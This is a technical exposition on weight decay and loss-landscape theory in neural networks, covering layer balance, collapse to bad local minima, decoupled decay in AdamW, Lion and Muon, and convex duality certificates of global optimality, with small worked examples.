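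The weight decay penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² guarantees that the training objective has a minimum if the data loss L is continuous and never negative. Any θ longer than √(2L(0)/λ) has a penalty above L(0), so it is worse than θ = 0. Any minimum must therefore lie in the closed ball of that radius, and a continuous function always attains its minimum on a closed ball. For example, log(1 + e^(−w)) has no minimum, but adding (λ/2)w² with λ = 0.01 creates one at w ≈ 3.36.

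If the penalty doesn't grow in every direction, a global minimum may not exist. For example, if only a is penalised in the two-weight model, the loss is ½(ab − 1)² + (λ/2)a². Setting a = 1/b and increasing b brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, but it can't reach zero, because that would need both a = 0 and ab = 1. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, prove that a global minimum exists for linear networks of any depth when every layer has a positive decay strength, and note that one may not exist if even one strength is zero.

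### Why layers end up balanced

The two weights ended up equal in size for a reason that applies to much larger networks. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by c > 0 and another layer's by 1/c leaves the output unchanged, and with it the data loss. Only the penalty on those two layers changes:

(λ/2)(c²‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²/c²).

In a linear or ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights W₁ by c > 0 and another's W₂ by 1/c leaves the network's output unchanged, so only the weight decay penalty (λ/2)(c²‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²/c²) depends on c. The penalty's slope at c = 1 is λ(‖W₁‖² − ‖W₂‖²), which must be zero at a local minimum, so all layers have the same sum of squared weights. The same argument applies to a single hidden ReLU neuron, whose input weights must have the same length as its output weights. If the layers have different decay strengths, the strength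 times the squared length must be equal across layers, as Ziyin and colleagues show for linear networks with one hidden layer.

For linear networks, Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025) prove a stronger form of balance in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*. At every stationary point, neighbouring layers with equal weight decay strength satisfy W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂. If all layers have equal strength, they therefore share the same nonzero singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions).

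Balance lets us rewrite the penalty in terms of what the network computes. If K weights multiply to a product p, the cheapest way to produce p is to give each weight the size |p|^(1/K), which costs

(Kλ/2)·|p|^(2/K).

The smallest weight decay penalty for a product p is (λ/2)p² when p is a single weight, λ|p| when it is a product of two weights, as in the margin problem, and 1.5λ|p|^(2/3) when it is a product of three. Penalties with a power of 1 or less favour solutions with many exact zeros. *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train sparse networks by representing each weight as a product of K factors and applying ordinary weight decay to the factors. When the factors are matrices, the penalty acts on the singular values of the product. This helps explain why deep linear networks with the smallest weights compute low-rank maps, a known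 result recalled in *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025).

### Collapse to zero

The power 2/K determines whether weight decay can trap training at zero. Without the penalty, the data loss ½(p − 1)² has slope −1 at p = 0, so training increases the product. With two weights, the penalty λ|p| has slope λ for positive p, so zero is a minimum only if λ is at least 1. This is consistent with the Hessian of the penalised loss at the origin, which has eigenvalues λ + 1 and λ − 1. With three weights, the slope of |p|^(2/3) becomes infinite at zero, so the penalty makes zero a local minimum for any positive λ, however small.

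In terms of the weights, the loss is

½(abc − 1)² + (λ/2)(a² + b² + c²).

The Hessian of the data loss is zero at the origin, so the penalised loss has Hessian λI there, and the origin is a strict local minimum for every positive λ.

At the other stationary points, a, b and c have the same size t, their product is positive, and

t − t⁴ = λ.

For λ = 0.1, the solutions are t ≈ 0.964 and t ≈ 0.1001. At a = b = c = 0.964 the loss is about 0.145, the global minimum, compared with 0.5 at the origin. At t = 0.1001 there is a saddle with loss 0.5005, on the ridge between this minimum and the origin. The ridge is only 0.0005 higher than the origin, but gradient descent can't cross it. Without the penalty, weights that all start at 0.1 reach a global minimum. With the penalty, they shrink to zero from 0.1 but grow to 0.964 from 0.11.

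| λ | Two weights: output at the global minimum | Two weights: origin | Three weights: output at the global minimum | Three weights: origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | saddle | 0.90 | bad local minimum |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | saddle | 0.65 | bad local minimum |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | saddle | 0 | global minimum |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | saddle | 0 | only stationary point |
| 1.2 | 0 | global minimum | 0 | only stationary point |

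With two weights, the best output falls steadily to zero as λ rises to 1. With three, it falls to ½ at λ ≈ 0.397 and then jumps to zero. Between 0.397 and 0.472, a nonzero solution is still a local minimum, but its loss is higher than that of the zero solution. Above 0.472, no nonzero solution exists, because the equation t − t⁴ = λ has no solution.

### Theorems for linear networks

Ziyin and colleagues proved that this difference between two and three layers holds for linear networks of any width with one output. Their loss is the average squared error, which may include random noise on the hidden units, plus a decay term γ‖W‖² for each layer. With one hidden layer, the origin is the global minimum exactly when ‖E[xy]‖² ≤ γ₁γ₂, where E[xy] is the average of input times target output and γ₁ and γ₂ are the decay strengths. In the two-weight model, E[xy] is 1, so the threshold is λ = 1. With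 two or more hidden layers, the origin is always a local minimum.

Kawaguchi proved that linear networks of any depth have no bad local minima without weight decay, so the penalty creates the ones that appear with it. Ziyin and colleagues point out that standard random initialisation places weights roughly 1/√width from zero, and that the region from which training converges to the bad minimum can be wider than this when inputs and outputs are weakly related. When they trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight decay, its accuracy eventually fell to that of a trivial model, which never happened with a linear regressor.

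Chen, Jiang and Wang classified every stationary point for linear networks with several outputs, fitted to a target matrix Y. Each stationary point reproduces some of Y's singular values, shrunk by the penalty, and sets the others to zero. With three layers of equal strength λ, a reproduced singular value y gives every layer a singular value t that satisfies

y·t − t⁴ = λ,

which for y = 1 is the three-weight equation. (Their theorems leave out the case where every layer is a single number.) A stationary point is a local minimum when it reproduces the largest singular values, however many, and uses the larger solution t for each.

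If Y has singular values 2 and 1, λ = 0.1 and the layers are at least two units wide, there are three kinds of local minimum. Those that reproduce both values have a penalised loss of 0.38 and are the global minima. Those that reproduce only the larger value have a loss of 0.73, and those that reproduce neither have a loss of 2.5.

They also prove that, except at the values of λ where the two solutions for t merge, every other stationary point has a direction of negative curvature. So gradient descent from a random start almost always ends at a local minimum. In the three-weight model, the penalty thus replaces a flat saddle, which gradient descent from a random start eventually leaves, with a local minimum that traps runs starting nearby.

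Convergence results for networks with activation functions have to rule this trap out by assumption. Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, prove that gradient descent with weight decay enters a neighbourhood of the global minima of the data loss. They assume that the origin is a stationary point of the data loss L, and that

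∇L(θ)·θ ≥ −ρ‖∇L(θ)‖²

wherever the gradient isn't very small, with λ below 1/(2ρ). In the three-weight model, the left side at a = b = c = 0.1 is about −10 times the squared gradient. So ρ must be at least 10 and λ below 0.05, which excludes the collapse at λ = 0.1. Treating the gradient at that point as very small doesn't help, because the guarantee on the loss then applies only to longer weight vectors.

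### Weights whose scale has no effect

Many networks, including ResNets and transformers, contain normalisation layers, which divide a layer's output by its size. Multiplying the weights w before such a layer by any c > 0 leaves the network's output unchanged. Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022) prove in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent* that with weight decay such a network has no stationary point where these weights are nonzero. Scaling w doesn't change the data loss, so the data loss's gradient has no component along w. The penalty's gradient, λw, points along w, so the two can't cancel.

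Shrinking w always lowers the penalty and never changes the data loss, so the penalised loss has no minimum with nonzero w. The normalised output is undefined at w = 0, so the data loss isn't continuous there and the earlier existence argument doesn't apply.

Suppose a model with weights a and b has output a/√(a² + b²) and the correct output is 0, so the data loss is ½a²/(a² + b²). The best direction has a = 0. Suppose also that training has nearly reached this direction, with b = 1 and a tiny but nonzero. The data gradient is almost zero, so weight decay shrinks b. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η and weight decay coefficient λ multiplies a by about 1 − ηλ − η/b², which falls below −1 once b² is less than about η/2. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, this happens after about 1,500 steps, at b ≈ 0.22. After that, a changes sign at every step and grows, and the larger gradient lengthens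 the weight vector again. Training keeps moving around the best direction without settling at a stationary point.

Ahn and colleagues suggest that gradient descent enters the unstable regime, where the largest Hessian eigenvalue exceeds 2/η, partly because there are no stationary points. In practice, normalisation layers add a small constant to the denominator, which makes stationary points possible, but only where the quantity being normalised is about as small as the constant. The curvature there is very large.

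With small batches, noise keeps the gradient g from vanishing, and the length of the weights can reach a balance. Because g is perpendicular to w, each step adds η²‖g‖² to the squared length, while decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². When the two are equal, each step turns the weights by an angle of about

η‖g‖/‖w‖ = √(2ηλ).

At steady state, with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the weights turn by 0.01 radians, or 0.57 degrees, per step, whatever the size of the loss. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (Saether, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found this steady state in both the length of the weights and how far they turn.

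For a scale-invariant weight vector w, the balance between weight decay and gradient steps also makes the gradient longer as the learning rate η falls. The gradient's length is inversely proportional to ‖w‖, so if its length at ‖w‖ = 1 stays fixed, its length at balance is proportional to (λ/η)^(1/4), where λ is the weight decay coefficient. Dividing the learning rate by 16 therefore doubles the gradient's length at balance. This fits Defazio's explanation of why gradients grew near the end of training.

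Weight decay doesn't end the unstable regime in other networks either. Saether and colleagues trained a fully connected ReLU network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with learning rate 0.02 and decay strength 0.02. A simple calculation predicts that the largest Hessian eigenvalue will hover at 2/0.02 − 0.02 = 99.98. It hovered around 80, yet the loss still oscillated as it does at the edge of instability. In convolutional networks, weight decay damped these oscillations.

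### Decoupled weight decay

Plain gradient descent on the penalised loss shrinks the weights by a constant factor and then subtracts the data gradient:

new w = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w).

With Adam, adding a squared penalty to the loss differs from shrinking the weights directly, because Adam also rescales the penalty's gradient. AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, uses decoupled weight decay, which multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ and subtracts Adam's update for the data loss alone. AdamW therefore no longer minimises the data loss plus a squared penalty.

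Sign-based updates show what it does instead. Suppose that each weight moves by

new w = (1 − ηλ)w − η·sign(g),

where g is the slope of the data loss. If w comes to rest where g isn't zero, then λw = −sign(g), so w is 1/λ or −1/λ and the data loss is still pushing it outwards. Otherwise g is zero and |w| is at most 1/λ, since the sign can flip between steps and average out to anything between −1 and 1. These are the KKT conditions for minimising the data loss subject to |w| ≤ 1/λ, with the boundary acting as a wall.

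On the earlier loss (w − 2)² with λ = 1, the sign-based rule ends at the wall, w = 1, and the squared penalty gives w = 1.33. With λ = 0.1, the wall is at w = 10, so decay has no effect on the sign-based rule's solution, which is w = 2 if the learning rate shrinks to zero. The squared penalty still lowers w to 1.90.

| Optimiser | Constraint set by decoupled decay | What the theorem establishes |
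|---|---|---|
| AdamW | every weight at most 1/λ in size | if the weights converge, they converge to a KKT point |
| Lion | every weight at most 1/λ in size | approach to KKT points, with a rate |
| Muon | spectral norm of each weight matrix at most 1/λ | convergence to KKT points, with a rate |

*Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) proves the AdamW result for training on the full data, with learning rates that never increase but sum to infinity. The result also requires Adam's average of past gradients to discount old values at least as fast as its average of their squares, and the paper gives a counterexample when this fails. If the loss is convex, the limit is the constrained minimum.

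Lion is an optimiser that moves every weight by the sign of a running average of gradients. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) measures how far a point is from satisfying the KKT conditions by

‖∇L‖₁ + λ·(θ·∇L),

where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. Inside the box this quantity is never negative, and it is zero exactly at KKT points. After K steps it is at most of order √d/K^(1/4), where d is the number of weights.

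Muon replaces all the singular values of its averaged gradient with 1, so each update has spectral norm 1. By the triangle inequality, if a weight matrix's spectral norm exceeds 1/λ, the excess is multiplied by at most 1 − ηλ at each step. In *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, Chen, Li and Liu (2025) prove that the weights approach, at this rate, the region where the norm is at most 1/λ, and never leave it once inside. They also prove that, for smooth losses and under conditions on the learning rate, the weights converge to a KKT point. With noisy batches and fixed settings, their bound on the distance from the KKT conditions levels off at a value that depends on the batch size.

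The update can also be read as a step of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a classical method for constrained problems. Each step moves the weights a fraction ηλ of the way towards the point in the allowed region where a linear approximation of the loss is lowest. Xie and Li give this interpretation, and *LionMuon* (2026) extends it to a method that alternates Lion and Muon steps.

In the running example with λ = 0.1, the box allows weights up to 10, so every point of ab = 1 from (0.1, 10) to (10, 0.1) satisfies the KKT conditions. These conditions alone therefore narrow the choice very little, but the sign-based rule narrows it further. Near the curve, both slopes have the same sign at every step, so both weights receive the same average push and can rest only when λa = λb. With small steps, the weights drift along the curve to (1, 1).

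The three-weight model doesn't collapse under this rule. At a = b = c = 0.1 the slopes are small but negative, and the update doesn't depend on their size, so each weight grows by almost η per step until their product reaches 1. The origin is still a KKT point, because the gradient there is zero, but it isn't a local minimum of the constrained problem.

A matrix's largest entry never exceeds its spectral norm, so for the same λ, Muon's constraint is tighter than AdamW's. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with 0.1 in every position has spectral norm 100. With λ = 0.1, AdamW's constraint allows this matrix but Muon's excludes it. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, trained GPT-2 with both optimisers and found that the singular values had outliers under AdamW and were more concentrated under Muon. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, they constructed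 a small example in which every path between the zero-loss solutions AdamW reaches and those Muon reaches passes through higher loss. In sufficiently wide networks, the zero-loss solutions allowed by any single optimiser form one connected set.

In *Cautious Weight Decay*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) propose decaying only the weights that the optimiser's own update is already shrinking, to keep the original loss as the objective. Training then approaches stationary points of the data loss and moves along them while it can shrink some weights without enlarging others. They report lower validation loss than with standard decay for language models with 338 million to 2 billion parameters. In the two-weight model, however, cautious decay would not favour any solution, because moving along ab = 1 shrinks one weight only by enlarging the other. Training could therefore stop at (10, 0.1) as well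 as at (1, 1).

### Learned features from the stationarity equation

With the squared penalty, a stationary point also carries information about what the network has learned. Take any weight matrix W that multiplies an internal vector h, and let ℓᵢ be the data loss on example i. Stationarity in W reads

λW + (1/n) Σ (∂ℓᵢ/∂(Whᵢ)) hᵢᵀ = 0.

Multiplying from the left by Wᵀ and applying the chain rule gives

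WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σ (∂ℓᵢ/∂hᵢ) hᵢᵀ.

This is the Features at Convergence Theorem (FACT), from the 2025 paper of the same name by Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues. The left side shows which directions of h the layer amplifies, which are its learned features. The right side expresses them in terms of the layer's inputs and the remaining slopes of the loss. In the two-weight model, the first layer's input is 1 and the slope of the loss with respect to it is (ab − 1)ab = −λ(1 − λ). Dividing by −λ gives 1 − λ, which equals a².

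The theorem is an alternative to the Neural Feature Ansatz, a conjecture based on experiments that WᵀW is proportional to some power of the average of (∂f/∂h)(∂f/∂h)ᵀ, which measures how sensitive the output f is to each direction of h. For deep linear networks with balanced layers, the power is 1/L, where L is the number of layers. If the whole network has a singular value s, each layer has s^(1/L), so WᵀW has s^(2/L) while the sensitivity matrix has s². Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove this for linear networks whose layers start balanced, and show that weight decay makes it hold eventually from other starts. They also give examples of networks with activation functions for which the conjecture fails even when the fit is arbitrarily good.

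Boix-Adsera and colleagues deliberately constructed a case where the conjecture fails. The target is 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and almost every input is (1, 1, 0, 0). On these inputs the output is sensitive only to x₁ and x₂, so the conjecture predicts features in those coordinates. But fitting x₃x₄ takes larger weights because its coefficient is 50 times larger. In a trained network with ten hidden neurons, the cosine similarity between the prediction and WᵀW was below 0.068 for the conjecture and 0.994 for FACT. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five-layer ReLU networks trained until they nearly fitted the data, FACT generally matched WᵀW better than the conjecture did.

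The equation can also be used in a learning algorithm that alternates between fitting a kernel model (a predictor based on similarities between examples) and updating the model's feature matrix with the right side of FACT. This algorithm's average accuracy over 120 tabular datasets was 85.2%, compared with 85.1% for the version based on the conjecture and 83.7% without feature learning.

FACT follows from stationarity, which is necessary but not sufficient for a global minimum, so it also holds at saddles and bad local minima. At the collapsed origin, both sides are zero. FACT also applies only when the run is close to a stationary point of the penalised loss. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the correlation with WᵀW stayed low for most of training and rose sharply only at the end. Decoupled decay changes the stationarity condition. When AdamW converges to a point strictly inside its box, the gradient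 of the data loss is zero there, so the right side of FACT is zero even though W isn't.

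## Proving that a trained network is globally optimal

Proving that a trained network is globally optimal requires a lower bound on the loss of all networks of the same kind. If the trained network's loss equals the bound, it is a global minimum. Otherwise, its loss exceeds the minimum by at most the difference. To prove that the network isn't optimal, it is enough to find one of the same kind with a lower loss.

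### Zero as a lower bound

The simplest lower bound on the loss is zero, because squared error, the logistic penalty and cross-entropy are never negative. A network whose loss reaches zero is therefore at a global minimum, whatever its architecture and training method. This is how we knew that every point of ab = 1 is a global minimum of the two-weight model. A loss of 0.002 is within 0.002 of the lowest possible value, but this doesn't prove that the network is optimal.

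The zero bound is weak when the lowest achievable loss is well above zero. Suppose a passage occurs four times in the training data of a language model, followed three times by one token and once by another. The best prediction gives them probabilities ¾ and ¼, for an average loss of 0.56. In principle one could compute the lowest possible loss for a whole data set this way, but it would be close to zero because nearly every long passage occurs only once. A model with 124 million parameters can't reach that loss by memorising the data, as a model with unlimited parameters could. For the run in the first section that ended at 2.99, the zero bound therefore shows only that the minimum is between 0 and 2.99.

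Weight decay causes the same difficulty, even when the data are easy to fit. In the two-weight model with λ = 0.1, the lowest penalised loss is 0.095, so a run that reaches this minimum cannot be proved optimal by showing that its loss is zero.

### A convex program for one hidden layer

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and weight decay, there is a way to compute the lowest loss exactly. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, showed that the training problem has the same optimal value as a convex program. Let the network be f(x) = Σ αⱼ·max(uⱼ·x, 0), without biases, and let training minimise

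½ Σₖ (f(xₖ) − yₖ)² + (λ/2) Σⱼ (‖uⱼ‖² + αⱼ²).

The derivation takes three steps.

As in the previous section, weight decay makes ‖u‖ = |α| for each neuron at a minimum. If we combine u and |α| into w = |α|·u, the neuron's penalty is λ‖w‖.

A neuron is on for some training examples and off for the others. While this pattern is fixed, the neuron's output is linear in w, because it equals w·xₖ (or −w·xₖ if α is negative) on the examples where the neuron is on and zero elsewhere. The pattern holds as long as w satisfies the linear inequalities w·xₖ ≥ 0 where the neuron is on and w·xₖ ≤ 0 where it is off.

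Two neurons with the same pattern and the same sign of α can be merged into one neuron whose vector is the sum of theirs. The outputs stay the same, and the penalty doesn't increase, because the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. One vector per pattern and sign is therefore enough.

The result is a program with a fixed list of unknowns. Each pattern i gets a vector vᵢ for positive output weights and a vector wᵢ for negative ones, and we minimise

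½ Σₖ (Σᵢ (vᵢ − wᵢ)·xₖ − yₖ)² + λ Σᵢ (‖vᵢ‖ + ‖wᵢ‖),

where the inner sum runs over the patterns that are on for example k. The squared error of a linear function is convex, lengths are convex and the constraints are linear, so every local minimum is global. The penalty on lengths sets most of the vectors to exactly zero. Each nonzero vector v becomes a neuron with u = v/√‖v‖ and α = √‖v‖, or −√‖v‖ if the vector belongs to the negative group. The equivalence holds once the network has as many neurons as the solution has nonzero vectors, and some solution has at most n + 1 of them for n examples.

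### Two data points

Take the inputs 1 and −1, both with correct output 1, and λ = 0.1. A neuron with a positive input weight is on only for the first example, and one with a negative input weight only for the second. Negative output weights don't help here, so the program reduces to minimising

½(v₁ − 1)² + ½(v₂ − 1)² + 0.1(v₁ + v₂)

over non-negative numbers v₁ and v₂, the sizes of the two neurons. The solution is v₁ = v₂ = 0.9, with a penalised loss of 0.19.

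Now suppose that a network with two neurons starts with both input weights positive. Both neurons stay off for the input −1, so the lowest penalised loss they can reach is 0.595, with outputs of 0.9 for the input 1 and 0 for the input −1. Small changes to the weights can't lower this loss, so the network is at a bad local minimum.

**A lower bound from n numbers.** We can check both networks without solving the program, by weak duality. Choose a number rₖ for each example so that

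|Σ rₖ·max(u·xₖ, 0)| ≤ λ for every u of length 1.

Then no network of this form, of any width, has a penalised loss below Σ rₖyₖ − ½Σ rₖ². Since a square is never negative, the data loss is at least Σ rₖ(yₖ − f(xₖ)) − ½Σ rₖ². The penalty is at least λ Σ ‖uⱼ‖·|αⱼ|, which by the condition on r is at least Σ rₖf(xₖ). Adding these two bounds cancels the terms in f and gives the result.

At a global minimum of a wide enough network, the errors yₖ − f(xₖ) are the best choice of r. For the network with a neuron on each side, the errors are (0.1, 0.1). They satisfy the condition and give a bound of 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19, which equals the network's loss. The errors are therefore a certificate that the network is optimal.

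For the stuck network, the errors are (0.1, 1). At u = −1 the sum is 1, which is ten times too large, so we divide both errors by ten. The resulting pair, (0.01, 0.1), gives a bound of 0.105.

| Network | Outputs for 1 and −1 | Penalised loss | Lower bound from its own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron on each side | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Both neurons on the same side | 0.9 and 0 | 0.595 | 0.105 |

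The second row alone shows that the stuck network is at most 0.49 above the minimum. The true distance is 0.405. This dual bound doesn't require the network to be at a stationary point, so it also applies to training runs that never converge.

### What a stationary point is missing

The stuck network also solves the convex program if we delete the pattern that is on for −1. *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci, 2020) proves that every Clarke stationary point of the penalised loss corresponds to a global optimum of the program restricted to the patterns of the network's own neurons. In these patterns, an example exactly at a neuron's kink counts as a third state, besides on and off. *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2023) extends the result to other piecewise linear activations, such as leaky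 ReLU and the absolute value.

At a stationary point, weight decay forces each neuron to be balanced and neurons with the same pattern and sign to point in the same direction. The remaining stationarity equations are the KKT conditions of the restricted program. That program is convex, so the conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. Any excess loss at a stationary point therefore comes entirely from patterns that no neuron has.

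The condition above gives a test for whether a stationary network is globally optimal. The test sets the numbers rₖ to the network's errors and searches for a u of length 1 that violates the condition. The sum is linear in u within each pattern, so the search is one small convex problem per pattern. If no u violates the condition, the network is a global minimum. Otherwise, adding a small neuron in the direction of a violating u lowers the loss, provided its output weight has the right sign. For the stuck network, the search finds u = −1, the direction of the missing neuron.

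If a network fails the test, some network has a lower loss, but that network may be wider. For example, a single neuron can't reach a loss below 0.595 on the two data points, because it can't be active on both inputs. The test still rejects the single-neuron network that reaches 0.595. Once a network is as wide as the convex solution requires, it is globally optimal if and only if it passes the test.

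Wang and colleagues also work through an example with three data points, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with correct outputs 1, 0 and 0 and λ = 0.1. There are six patterns, and the program uses only the one where the neuron is on for the first and third points, with the vector (0.86, −0.79). The errors are about (0.141, 0, −0.068). The sum for these errors never exceeds 0.1 for any u of length 1, and both the loss and the lower bound are 0.129. When they ran gradient descent with five neurons, every neuron ended either at zero or as a scaled copy of this one, so the runs had found the global minimum.

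If a network has at least n + 1 neurons more than the smallest optimal network, there is provably a path from any starting weights, including a bad local minimum, to a global minimum, and the loss never rises along it. In the two-point example, even two neurons are enough. The stuck neurons can merge into one without changing the loss, and the other, now at zero, can then grow on the other side. Gradient descent doesn't take this path because the gradient is zero all along its flat part.

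### Too many patterns, too many layers

The number of patterns is at most

2·[C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, r−1)],

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1, and r is the rank of the data, the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. For 1,000 examples, this is 2,000 patterns at rank 2, about a million at rank 3 and about 5 × 10²¹ at rank 10. For a fixed rank, the cost of solving the program is polynomial in n, but the exponent is 3r. In convolutional networks the rank is at most the number of weights in a filter, which is 9 for a 3 × 3 filter on a single channel, and n²⁷ is out of reach for any real data set. Pilanci and Ergen note that the exponential dependence on the dimension can't be removed unless P = NP.

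In practice, people sample patterns by drawing random vectors u and keeping the patterns they produce. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) trains on human preferences this way. It relies on an earlier result that, under mild conditions, the sampled program has the same optimum as the original problem. If the sample misses a needed pattern, the solver's certificate proves optimality only for the sampled program. In the two-point example, ten random draws all fall on the same side about once in 500 attempts, and the solver would then certify 0.595 as optimal. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) instead reduces the number of patterns by assuming that most weights are zero.

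Depth is a separate obstacle because it can leave the dual bound below the true minimum. Wang, Ergen and Pilanci (2021), in *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap*, computed the gap for linear networks that fit their data exactly with the smallest weights. With three or more layers and several outputs, these networks have a gap unless the nonzero singular values of the fitted map are all equal. For three layers and singular values 2 and 1, if the first layer's length is fixed at 1, the smallest possible sum of the last layer's row lengths is 4.16, but the dual bound is 3.

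The duality gap arises because weight decay's penalty on a product p of K weights is proportional to |p|^(2/K), which isn't convex for K ≥ 3. Penalising the K-th power of each layer's length instead of its square makes the penalty proportional to |p|. With this change, and with many separate networks whose outputs are added together, the gap is provably zero at any depth for linear and ReLU networks. The guarantee therefore applies to a different architecture and penalty from the ones developers usually use. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) gives an exact convex form for ordinary networks of any depth, but solving it requires deciding which matrices can be written as BBᵀ with no negative entry in B, which is NP-hard.

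### A rank test for deep linear networks

Every stationary point of a deep linear network trained on squared error without weight decay is either a global minimum or a saddle. *Global optimality conditions for deep neural networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2017) proves that, if every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output, a stationary point is a global minimum exactly when the product of all the weight matrices has full rank.

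In the three-weight model, the product is the single number abc, which has full rank if it isn't zero. The stationary points with abc = 1 pass the rank test and the origin fails it. The second-order tests couldn't classify the origin, because the Hessian there is zero.

The proof that full rank is sufficient is short when there are no more outputs than inputs. Let E = (PX − Y)Xᵀ, where P is the product of all the weight matrices and the columns of X and Y are the inputs and correct outputs. The gradient for the first layer is AᵀE, where A is the product of the other layers. If P has full rank, so does A, and AᵀE can be zero only if E is zero. E = 0 is the equation for the best linear fit, and no linear network can fit the data better. Full rank is also necessary because Yun and colleagues assume data for which the best fit has full rank.

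The proof also covers points that are only nearly stationary. The length of E is at most the length of the first layer's gradient divided by the smallest singular value of A. At a = b = c = 0.1 in the three-weight model, the gradient for a has size 0.00999 and A is bc = 0.01, so the bound on the size of E is 0.999, which is its actual size. A small gradient is good evidence of a global minimum only when the smallest singular value of A isn't also small.

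If some hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, a stationary point can have the highest possible rank without being globally optimal. For example, if the target matrix has singular values 2 and 1 and the hidden layer has one unit, fitting either singular value gives a stationary point of the highest possible rank, but the loss is ½ when the network fits the larger one and 2 when it fits the smaller one. The extended test therefore also requires that the layers after the narrowest one produce outputs in the directions of the largest singular values.

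*Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) gives a checkable condition for linear networks with other differentiable losses. The approach doesn't carry over to networks with activation functions. For those, Yun and colleagues have only sufficient conditions, which apply when the unknowns are functions rather than weights.

### Certificates for a single checkpoint

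One can audit a single set of weights instead of proving a theorem for a whole class of networks. *Training Under Challenge* (Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) proposes fixing the data, the objective, the architecture and a list of "challenges" in advance. Each challenge is a procedure that builds a complete alternative model, for example by recomputing the output layer exactly while the other layers stay fixed. If an alternative has a loss of 2.90 and the trained model has a loss of 2.99, the trained model is at least 0.09 above the minimum, and anyone can verify this by running the alternative.

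If no challenge finds a better model, the trained model may be optimal or the challenges may be weak. Yeganegi and colleagues prove that weak challenges can keep lowering the loss forever without reaching the global minimum. In their example, each challenge recomputes the output layer of a network with two ReLU neurons exactly, and training then catches up with the improved model. The loss falls every round but converges to a positive number, even though a network with zero loss exists. One neuron outputs zero on every training example, and changing the output weights cannot change that.

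For squared error, adding a measure of coverage gives an upper bound on how far the loss is above its minimum. If the best challenge provably lowers the loss by at least a fraction κ of its current value, but lowers it by only I, then the loss is at most I/κ. This applies the logic of the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality to one checkpoint.

One test of the bound used ResNet-18, an image network, trained to imitate a teacher network that it could copy exactly, so the lowest possible loss was known to be zero. The audit used 24 images and eight challenges at each of five checkpoints. At the last checkpoint, the improvement was 0.635 and κ was 0.109, which gave a bound of 5.8. The true distance was 2.96. Across the checkpoints, the bound was 1.74 to 3.02 times the true distance, while a version that guards against the worst possible errors was 480 to 6,449 times too large.

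However, this bound can't improve on the zero bound. It is an upper bound on the loss, and since the loss is never negative, the loss is already an upper bound on the distance from the minimum. At the last checkpoint, reading off the loss gives its exact value, 2.96. The experiment shows that the calculation works on a real architecture, but a useful certificate needs a lower bound on the minimum loss that is above zero. The paper gives a sharper version for that case, which requires information about the errors at the optimum.

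If all of a network's weights are frozen except those of a small added ReLU module with one hidden layer, the dual bound of Pilanci and Ergen gives a lower bound on the module's training objective. Yeganegi and colleagues alternate between improving the module and tightening the bound. In one test with data of rank 2, the objective and the bound ended within 0.0000004 of each other. This proves that the module is almost optimal given the frozen weights, but it doesn't show whether other values of those weights would be better.

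### Certificate matrices for finished networks

Work on verifying trained networks uses a related kind of certificate. The weights are fixed, and the aim is to check whether the output stays within safe limits for every input in some region. Finding the worst input is a non-convex minimisation, and a local minimum isn't good enough because a worse input might exist elsewhere.

Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, replace this problem with a convex one whose unknown is a matrix Z with no negative eigenvalues and no negative entries. The convex problem's optimal value is a lower bound on the worst output. To save computation, they write Z as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. This factorization makes the problem non-convex again. After a local search, they build a certificate matrix from the objective, the constraints and the KKT multipliers. If this matrix has no negative eigenvalues,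 the local search has found the global optimum of the convex problem.

The earlier problem of minimising −x² subject to (x + 1)(x − 2) ≤ 0 shows how this works. At the global minimum x = 2, the multiplier is 4/3 and the Lagrangian exceeds its value there by (x − 2)²/3. Written as a quadratic form in (x, 1), this difference has the matrix

[ 1/3  −2/3 ; −2/3  4/3 ],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its eigenvalues are 0 and 5/3, so the certificate succeeds. At the bad local minimum x = −1, the multiplier is 2/3 and the same construction gives eigenvalues 0 and −2/3, so there is no certificate.

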